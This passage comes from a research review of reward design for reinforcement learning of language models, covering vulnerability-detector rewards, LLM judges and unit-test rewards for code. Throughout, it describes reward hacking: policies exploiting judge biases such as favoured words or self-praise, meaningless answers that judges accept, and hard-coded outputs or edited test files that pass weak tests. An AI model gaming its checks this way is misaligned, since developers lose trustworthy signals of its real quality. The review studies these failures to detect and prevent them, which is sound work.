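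Once the detector labels every function "safe", further training can't correct it. Its responses to any given function all receive the same reward, −1 if the function is vulnerable and +1 if it is repaired, so every advantage is zero. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model could have slowed the collapse, but Li and colleagues had switched it off.

The detector started from a better position under the root-cause reward. On the test set, the SFT model found the known cause in 17.3% of its responses to vulnerable functions. Its precision implies that it wrongly reported the same cause in about 5.4% of its responses to repaired functions. With *p* = 17.3% and *q* = 94.6%, its average reward would be about 0.12. Switching to "safe" would have lowered the reward, so the reward would not have led GRPO to favour that switch.

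Training with the root-cause reward then made the detector more likely to report a known flaw, both before and after its repair. In the best such run, recall rose to 24.1% and the rate of false reports on repaired functions rose to about 7.9%, giving an average reward of about 0.16.

### How the rewards treat other flaws in repaired code

Li and colleagues do not state whether the CWE reward was strict or lenient. They define it as a match between the predicted category and the true one, which is clear for vulnerable functions but not for repaired ones. When they evaluate detectors by CWE category, they use the lenient rule, which counts a response to a repaired function as correct if it reports no flaw or names an unrelated category. The reward may have worked the same way. But then a detector that could not tell the versions apart would have lost no reward by reporting flaws, and the average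 reward would not explain the collapse, which a strict rule would explain more easily.

Even a lenient CWE reward would score some reports lower than the root-cause judge does. Suppose a response to the repaired Intel driver function falsely claims that the result of `devm_kcalloc` is unchecked. The CWE reward gives this claim −1 because it matches the category of the old flaw. The root-cause judge would give it +1, because it has explicit instructions to accept a flaw that is only similar to the old one, such as the same kind of error in a different place.

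| Response to a repaired function | Label | CWE | Root cause | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.4 or more |
| Reports a flaw of the same type with a different cause | −1 | −1 | +1 | probably −0.4 |
| Reports an unrelated flaw | −1 | unclear | +1 | 0.4 or more |

The entry "probably −0.4" reflects an ambiguity in the instructions. The checklist item is whether the response reports the old type of flaw, while the judge's scoring guide refers to the specific old vulnerability. If the judge goes by type, the specification reward partly corrects its own leniency towards lucky guesses. Blaming `devm_kcalloc` in both versions would then score 0.4 for the vulnerable function and −0.4 for the repaired one, an average of zero, which is no better than always saying "safe".

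The label reward penalises every report of a flaw in repaired code, even a correct report of an uncatalogued flaw. The root-cause reward penalises only reports that repeat the cause already fixed. So when Li and colleagues replaced the label reward with the root-cause reward, they changed both the standard for explanations of vulnerable code and the penalty for extra findings in repaired code. Some of the improvement may come from the second change, because a detector that isn't penalised for reporting other flaws is less likely to learn to stop reporting.

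Li and colleagues had a good reason to be lenient about reports on repaired functions, since their dataset does not record other flaws. But they could have tested how much this leniency contributed with another run that kept the root-cause standard for vulnerable functions and penalised every report on repaired ones, as the label reward does. If the detector had also improved in that run, the improvement would clearly have come from the root-cause standard.

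### A test that uses the criterion of one reward

The root-cause reward had another advantage because the test used the same criterion. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged root causes in both training and the test, with the same instructions. The detectors trained on labels and categories were tested on a criterion that their rewards did not include. One would expect the root-cause detector to do better on this test even if it had learned nothing else useful.

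Still, this can't explain all the results. The label-trained detector lost some of the ability it had before GRPO, while the others improved. And the detector trained with the specification reward got the highest F1 on the root-cause test, even though that reward used different instructions and scoring. If the root-cause detector had mainly learned to satisfy the wording of the judge's instructions, it should have scored highest on that test.

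However, the specification reward was not fully independent of the test. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the checklists and judged the responses against them, so any systematic error it makes could have affected both the training and the test. A manual check of 400 of its judgements found only one error, but the responses came from the untrained model, before GRPO could have adapted the policy to the judge. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) avoided using a judge when training agents to trigger known bugs, because it found a judge's verdicts inconsistent from run to run. It instead checked the vulnerability type and crash location against automatic crash reports.

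A second judge from another developer, or security experts who did not know which reward had produced each response, could have evaluated the four detectors more independently. A comparison of their plain label accuracy would also help. If the label-trained detector gave more accurate verdicts than the others while its explanations got worse, then the reward improved the accuracy it measured and harmed only the reasoning. If its verdicts got worse too, then the reward failed to improve even label accuracy.

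The experiment also covers only one small model and two closely related programming languages. Li and colleagues give a single score for each reward, without reporting how much scores vary between runs. They note that one run can take several days. The 12-point gap in F1 between the label and root-cause rewards is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 1.6-point gap between the root-cause and specification rewards could be due to chance.

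### How much the specification added

The specification reward has a somewhat larger lead on P-Pass@1. Li and colleagues report 18.90% for a detector trained with the root-cause reward and, in a separate set of results, 21.08% for one trained with the specification reward. The SFT model had scored 14.95%. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which generated the SFT examples, scored 21.55%, only 0.47 percentage points more than the specification-trained detector.

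Attributing the difference of 2.18 points to the specification is an inference, because the two figures don't come from a comparison in which only the reward changed. Other choices in training also affect the score. Li and colleagues kept the root-cause reward and changed only the order of the training examples, sorting the patch pairs from easy to hard and putting both versions of each function in the same batch. P-Pass@1 rose from 18.77% to 19.28%.

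Reordering the data raised F1 from 34.36% to 36.51%, compared with 35.98% for the specification reward. A developer could therefore have gained at least as much F1 by reordering the data as by writing a checklist for every function. The two methods might also be combined.

Chance could also account for part of the difference. The test set has 985 patch pairs with eight response pairs each. The standard error of the difference between two detectors would be about 0.6 points if all the response pairs were independent, and about 1.8 points if the eight for each patch pair were always all right or all wrong. The actual dependence is somewhere between these extremes, and testing both detectors on the same functions makes the comparison more precise than these figures suggest. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs.

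The specification could still plausibly help because of how the root-cause judge scores responses to repaired functions. The SFT model earned +1 from this judge on about 94.6% of those responses. If the responses were independent, about 64% of the groups of eight would contain only +1 rewards and would give GRPO no training signal. The real share is probably higher, because responses to the same function tend to succeed or fail together.

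The specification reward can still differ between responses in such a group. Suppose one response to the repaired Intel driver function says only that the code looks safe, while another points to the check on `pdata->name` and explains that the function now stops if the allocation fails. The root-cause reward gives both +1. The specification reward gives the first about 0.4 and the second 1, so training favours the response that noticed the repair. A detector that learns to look for the check should also notice more easily when it is missing, which is the skill P-Pass@1 measures.

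Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have used the checklists only for vulnerable functions in one run and only for repaired functions in another. If most of the gain came from the repaired functions, developers could omit the checklists for vulnerable functions, which are half of the total. Li and colleagues recommend the root-cause reward as the default because the specification reward gains little over it and requires a checklist for every training example, and these checklists may be incomplete or wrong.

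## Errors of the judge and policies that exploit them

Both rewards that improved the detector in the previous experiment depend on a judge. If the judge accepts a wrong explanation, GRPO reinforces it as if it were right. To choose a judge, Li and colleagues had three models assess 400 responses that the untrained Qwen3-4B gave for vulnerable functions, then checked the assessments by hand.

| Judge | Errors in 400 | Error rate |
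|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

In all 59 of its errors, GPT-4.1 mini accepted a wrong answer. Most of these answers named the right type of vulnerability, or a similar one, but gave a flawed explanation. *VULPO* (Li et al.) also reports that this judge often relied on surface keywords. The two GPT-OSS models occasionally misread a response, for example by stating that the response reported no vulnerability when it had reported one.

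If the judge accepts an answer with the right type but the wrong cause, it repeats the flaw of the coarse rewards. For example, the false claim about `devm_kcalloc` in the Intel driver would again earn the same advantage as the true explanation.

The overall error rate understates how often the judge accepts wrong explanations, because many of the 400 responses were easy to judge. In the sample of 400 that Li and colleagues used to compare labels with causes, 262 responses called the vulnerable code safe, 123 reported a flaw with the wrong cause and only 15 had the right cause. The two samples may not be the same, but both were drawn at random from the same model's responses. If they had a similar mix, GPT-4.1 mini accepted about 48% of the wrong explanations, even though it was right 85% of the time overall. Using it as the judge would then remove only about half of the false credit, leaving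 about four rewarded wrong explanations for every right one, compared with eight under the label reward.

### Why a check before training is not enough

GPT-OSS-120B, which Li and colleagues chose, did far better. But a sample of 400 can miss a rare weakness. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a kind of explanation that appears in one response in 1,000. A sample of 400 would contain no such response about two-thirds of the time, while one pass over the 15,594 training functions, with eight responses to each, would produce about 125. GRPO makes the policy more likely to repeat the ones the judge accepts, so the judge's error rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

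In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's errors changed during training. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, by which a judge scores a response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

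| Judge used in training | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by panel during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column covers all criteria and the second only those whose verdict had just changed in the policy's favour, so the denominators differ. Still, GRPO reinforces these changes, and up to about a quarter of them were wrong even with a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time. The flat trend is reassuring for Li and colleagues, who used the same judge, though on a different task.

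When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, exploiting its errors reduced the policy's actual quality. The policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge improved until the end of training.

### Re-scoring with a second judge

Li and colleagues tested for this problem by having Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that had played no part in the reward, re-score their trained detectors. The first detector below was trained with the specification reward. The *VULPO* detector was trained with a similar reward that gave extra weight to vulnerable functions and difficult examples.

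| Detector | Judge | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification reward | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.08 | 47.01 | 38.25 |
| Specification reward | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 20.89 | 48.63 | 38.45 |
| *VULPO* | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.60 | 53.91 | 40.09 |
| *VULPO* | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 22.32 | 54.01 | 39.04 |

The scores barely changed. Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

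$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.85 for the first detector and 0.81 for the second.

These values are high, but the judges can still disagree about individual responses. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of the responses. Chance agreement is then 68%, and a kappa of 0.85 means that the judges agree on about 95% of responses. The second judge rejects about one in eight of the responses that the first accepts, and accepts an equal number that the first rejects.

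The re-scoring is good evidence that the detectors did not just learn GPT-OSS-120B's quirks. The evidence would be stronger if the re-scoring also covered the SFT model from which training started, because a generally more lenient second judge could hide a loss. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking, avoids this problem by scoring the policy with two judges every 20 training steps. Exploitation widens the gap between the two score curves, which a constant difference in leniency would not do.

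A second judge also does little to catch errors that both judges share. Both rely heavily on the same reference text about each vulnerability. When *VULPO* tested GPT-OSS-120B as a detector without that text, the model scored a P-Pass@1 of only 22.16%. For most patch pairs, it could not reliably have found the flaw itself, so it has little basis for correcting a reference text that is vague or mistaken.

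Shared instructions cause a similar problem. The root-cause instructions allow extra findings, so two judges that followed them perfectly would both approve a correct analysis padded with invented flaws.

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of both problems. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that were not in the answer, or accepted answers that matched only the general topic. The last type resembles GPT-4.1 mini's typical error with vulnerabilities.

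The rubrics also had gaps. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarises the same work, a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something. Training made the answers more complete but also less concise and less accurate.

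### Training against a judge with a known bias

It is normally hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a weakness in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second checked for an irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word or self-praise. The reward was

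$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus without improving its answers. The clean score is itself a judge's opinion, so they also tested the trained models on benchmarks.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues tried four biases on each of two sets of tasks, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the step at which exploitation began and the final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

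| Reward | Instruction following: onset | Score | Health: onset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| No added bias | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Favoured words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Favoured tone | not exploited | – | 68 | 43.2 |
| Favoured format | 301 | 27.3 | not exploited | – |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |

All six models that exploited the bias scored below the model trained without it, and four scored below the untrained model. The bonus was large, so these results show what a strong bias can do rather than how much harm an ordinary judge causes.

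The policy found a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and the latest onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also strengthens the features that accompany them, giving the policy more chances to discover the bonus.

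If this explanation is right, a policy would quickly learn to exploit GPT-4.1 mini's weakness. In the sample of 400 labelled responses, 7 of the 15 with the right cause also had the right CWE, compared with 9 of the other 385. Rewarding correct causes would therefore also make correct CWEs more common, including in responses with wrong explanations.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without seeing the separate rewards. It compares early and late responses, because a habit may look harmless in a single response. The agent found all six cases, whereas simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three.

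### Which weakness a policy exploits first

A developer could also try to predict the exploitation before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a policy can learn to exploit an error only if it produces the relevant responses and the judge accepts them. They therefore multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is $N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3, meaning the policy would earn about three undeserved rewards per step from it at the start.

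Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematical problems against seven judges to study 14 patterns of empty or meaningless answers that such judges sometimes accept. The model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they first taught it the patterns at different frequencies through SFT. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

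A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of these answers correctly, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was fine-tuned from classified 93.3% correctly, and the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the meaningless answers, a weakness that a test on ordinary answers barely measures.

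All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. GRPO gives larger advantages to rare successes, and on a hard problem a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group that earns a reward. Vulnerability detection has many hard problems.

The exposure formula also shows why the choice of judge mattered for the detector. With 256 responses per step, half of them about vulnerable functions, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate would produce about 19 undeserved rewards per step. The policy already writes the kind of explanation that would earn them, so nobody would have to teach it the pattern first. GPT-OSS-120B would give about 0.3 undeserved rewards per step, even if its one error was a wrong acceptance. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, though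 that threshold may not carry over to vulnerability detection.

Exposure predicts only the first weakness. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the policy exploited another. Exposure had correctly predicted which in three of the four. Fixing known errors one at a time may therefore only redirect the policy to other errors. Two proposed remedies change the rubric more broadly. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training. *Rubric Dropout*, as *RubricArmor* describes it, randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy cannot adapt to a fixed list.

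### A detector as the reward for writing secure code

SecCoderX, a method for training models to write secure code, uses a vulnerability detector as the judge. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, started from collections of known vulnerabilities. They had a language model describe software projects in which each flaw could occur and write programming tasks likely to lead to it. This gave them 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE categories and five languages.

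The detector is based on Qwen3-8B. It was first trained on analyses written by GPT-4.1, then with GRPO on a binary reward for the correct label. When the code writer is trained, the detector receives the generated program and the one CWE category the task was meant to provoke, and labels the program secure or vulnerable. Including the category raised the detector's average F1 on four benchmarks from 63.98% to 67.90%. However, the label covers only the intended weakness, so a program with a different flaw can pass.

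A reward for security alone would favour an empty program, which contains no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues considered unit tests too costly to write for so many tasks. They instead compare each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training:

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format score $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is correctly enclosed, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector classifies the code as secure and 0 otherwise. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The last score, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures the similarity of the two programs' syntax trees from 0 to 1. These trees represent the programs' structure without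 variable names.

The product term makes security pay only if the program stays close to the original. It also determines how the detector's errors affect the writer, as these invented responses show:

| Program | Detector's verdict | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw repaired | secure (right) | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Flaw repaired | vulnerable (wrong) | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
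| Original with its flaw | vulnerable (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Original with its flaw | secure (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Almost empty | secure (right) | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 |

A false alarm removes the whole incentive to repair the flaw. A missed flaw is worse, because the unchanged program matches the original perfectly and so gets a higher reward than the repaired one. If the detector consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, training on this reward leads the writer to leave it in.

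The detector's average precision was 59% and its recall 81%, so about two in five of its alarms were false and it missed about one flaw in five. If half the test functions were vulnerable, it passed about 44% of the secure ones and 19% of the vulnerable ones. At those rates, the repaired program in the table would earn about 4.5 on average and the unchanged one about 3.1. Random errors on this scale slow learning, but the repaired program still earns more on average. Consistent errors do not average out, and a detector trained on labels may well make them because it can reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.

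Wu and colleagues tested the writers on two security benchmarks that have their own vulnerability checks, so the results do not depend on the detector used in training. They also report the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which counts a secure program only to the extent that it works. The table gives the averages before and after training, in per cent.

| Model | Secure | Functional | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
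| CodeLlama-7B | 44.0 → 49.0 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.6 → 55.4 | 52.4 → 51.0 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 → 54.0 | 57.3 → 56.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

The paper's main reported gain, about 10% in ESR, is relative and amounts to 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Functionality fell slightly on both Qwen models, although Wu and colleagues describe it as preserved. Training with two earlier methods left ESR 14% to 54% below that of the untrained models.

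When Wu and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model without the detector's reward, its security score was 5.95 points lower, at about 48.1%, barely above its score before training. Nearly all of the security gain therefore came from a detector with many false alarms. Removing the syntax-tree score lowered functionality by 5.55 points but raised security by 1.97, which would be expected if rewarding resemblance to the original code sometimes discourages repairs.

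## Programs rewarded for the tests they pass

Wu and colleagues had no unit tests for their tasks, but many ordinary programming problems already have them, so the trainer can compute the reward by running each program against the tests, without a judge. Masud and colleagues call execution the most faithful reward for this task, but say it is often sparse because few of the programs written for difficult problems work.

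### The four levels of CodeRL

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early method for training language models on test results, used a reward with four levels:

| Result of running the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| It does not compile | −1.0 |
| It stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes all tests | +1.0 |

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopted CodeRL's four reward levels unchanged, and Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) still modelled their code reward on CodeRL's in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*.

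The reward levels reflect how far a program got before it failed, which is only loosely related to how close it is to a solution. A program that prints 0 for every input gets −0.3, while a nearly correct one that crashes gets −0.6. A program that fails one test in a hundred gets the same −0.3 as one that fails them all. CodeRL predates GRPO, but if GRPO were applied to a group with rewards of −0.3, −0.6, −0.6 and −1.0, the program that always prints 0 would have an advantage of about +1.31.

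Le and colleagues supplemented the four numbers with a separate score for each token. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict which of the four results a program would produce, and used its internal states to estimate these scores. CodeRL therefore changed both the reward and how credit was assigned to individual tokens.

### All tests or a share of them

Most later work uses one of two simpler rewards. If a program passes a share $r$ of a problem's tests, the binary reward and the pass-rate reward are

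$$R_{\text{bin}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } r < 1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{pass}} = r$$

Under the binary reward, if no program in a group passes all the tests, every program gets 0 and the group gives GRPO no training signal. The pass-rate reward was meant to solve this problem. With ten tests, it can take eleven values.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards directly. (This team is not the one that trained the vulnerability detector.) They used three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and two algorithms. One algorithm was GRPO. The other, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation:

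$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The training set had 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and the test set had 403 newer problems. Each run made 768 updates, each based on 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. Li, Liu and colleagues used each batch for only one update, left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and kept all other settings the same for both rewards.

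The table gives test scores in per cent. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes all tests, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
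| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward scored higher in only one of these eight comparisons, by 0.3 points. On pass@16, the binary reward scored about 2 points higher in every row. But all rows share the same test problems, and Li, Liu and colleagues report one score per configuration, with no repeated runs. In the first row's setting, 15 test problems were solved only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. These results are good evidence that the pass-rate reward brought no sizeable gain, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

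With the pass-rate reward, the DeepSeek model improved faster early in training under GRPO but lost the lead later. Under RLOO the early lead was smaller. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial successes. Suppose one program in a group of four passes one test in ten and the others pass none. GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed all ten, whereas RLOO gives it +0.1.

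Two modified rewards did no better. One gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward afterwards, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as the binary reward alone.

### Why the denser reward did not help

The training data rule out the explanation that programs tend to pass all tests or none, which would make the pass rate nearly binary in practice. Among the groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained three or more distinct pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups passed some but not all tests. The policy therefore received many intermediate rewards, but these figures don't show what those rewards reinforced.

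Li, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, the program must multiply all the other cells together and return the remainder after dividing by 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and then divided by each cell. The product of a large grid is an enormous number, so the program ran out of time, but only after passing 84% of the tests. Taking remainders along the way would not fix it, because dividing a remainder does not generally give the right answer. A working method avoids division by multiplying the product of the cells before each position by the product of the cells after it.

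Suppose the policy writes four programs for this problem, which has ten tests. The programs are invented, but the first is modelled on the real one.

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, binary | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies everything, then divides; too slow | 8 | 0 | +1.72 |
| Multiplies the cells before and after; one wrong index | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Multiplies only the cells in the same row | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
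| Crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.78 |

The policy learns nothing from this group with the binary reward. The pass-rate reward makes it more likely to use the method that can't be completed and less likely to use the one that needs a single correction. The program with the wrong index gets the same penalty as the program based on a misreading of the problem. RLOO would give advantages with the same signs but smaller magnitudes (+0.73 for the first program and −0.20 for the second).

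The pass rate would have helped if the program with eight passes had used the right method and overlooked a special case. To find out which situation is typical, Li, Liu and colleagues took an early checkpoint of the DeepSeek model and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed all tests. For each problem they obtained a correct program $y^*$ from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They then applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed programs and measured how it changed the probability of the correct one:

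$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^*) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^*)$$

The changes clustered close to zero. When Li, Liu and colleagues applied the update from one program at a time, they found that many groups contained both programs that raised the probability of the correct solution and programs that lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled.

This measurement could miss some improvements, because a problem usually has many correct solutions and an update could make one of them more likely without affecting the particular text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The comparison case is also less informative than it looks. When Li, Liu and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, the correct program's probability rose clearly under both rewards, but we would expect that from reinforcing a near-copy of any text.

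More direct evidence comes from the failed programs, which DeepSeek-R1 compared with the correct solutions to classify their errors. The team counted a program as helpful if a small correction could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, relied on a shortcut fitted to the tests or was too slow. On 318 of the 392 problems, the group contained both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

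That share stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% with other judge instructions and with a second judge, GPT-5.4. The pass rate can also give a harmful program a positive advantage and a helpful one a negative advantage on the same problem. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the judge. The figure was 57.4% of problems with DeepSeek-R1, but only 23.0% with GPT-5.4 and the same instructions.

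In the 202 problems outside that 36.5%, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one. The pass rate is therefore a noisy but somewhat informative guide to progress, which is consistent with its early lead in training.

A more finely graded reward does not necessarily contain more information about why a response failed. The pass-rate reward has many values, but it uses the same test results as the binary reward. A program with a pass rate of 0.8 may have missed a special case, or its whole method may be wrong. Execution can also help locate the faulty lines, but a single pass rate discards that information and gives every token the same credit. The root-cause reward for the vulnerability detector had only two values, yet it improved the detector because those values depended on the explanation.

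The comparison covers only fairly small models and competition-style Python problems, and the team did not tune the settings separately for each reward. The pass rate may do better on problems where passing some of the tests usually reflects progress.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

If the tests are weak, a wrong program can earn the full reward. The program may be an attempt to solve the task that fails only on inputs the tests omit, or it may have hard-coded outputs, returning stored answers to the known tests instead of calculating them. If the policy can edit the test files, it can also make the tests pass without solving the task.

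The choice of reward affects how much reward a program can get by hard-coding answers. Suppose the prompt shows three of a problem's ten tests. A program that returns only those three stored answers gets 0.3 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the binary one. A program that always returns the same answer can also get a high pass rate if most tests expect that answer. Under the binary reward, hard-coding works only if the stored answers cover every test.

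In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured how programs that are wrong but don't game the tests affect training. The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. One set of GRPO runs used these tests for a binary reward, and the other used about 105 generated tests per task. Each set had five 400-step runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and only the tests differed between sets. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its threshold before collecting the data.

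The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the rest failed for reasons such as errors in the stronger tests or inputs outside the task's rules. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the stronger tests, so those programs received all of the group's positive credit.

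Yet the policy trained on the weak tests was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong answers. One likely reason is that these errors are specific to a task, so a mistake that three tests miss in one function gives the policy no trick to reuse on the next. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

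Other experiments found that weak tests did more damage. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which trained models for mathematics and code, accuracy on test problems dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers added problems whose weak tests accepted wrong programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which presents a method for generating tests that catch subtle bugs, reports large gains from training with better tests. Both used harder, competition-level problems, which may explain part of the difference.

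In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when false acceptance lowers the share of correct programs. Let *p* be the share of programs that the tests accept and *q* the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the tests accept every correct program, the share of correct programs is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises *p* from 50% to 80% while *q* rises from 20% to 60%. The average reward rises by 30 percentage points, but the share of correct programs falls from 40% to 32%. In Zhang's experiment *q* stayed roughly constant, so a rising reward did mean that more programs were correct.

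Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such a decline from the training record alone, because the prompts, programs and test results would look the same whether the accepted programs were right or wrong. Detecting it requires separate information about correctness, such as stronger tests or a manual check of some accepted programs.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

Tests can also be too narrow and reject correct repairs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. An agent sees a report of the problem and the code, but not the tests that decide its reward. The researchers used two language models to look for tests that might reject a correct repair, and counted an error only if the tests rejected a repair that the models judged reasonable. They found such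 errors in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%).

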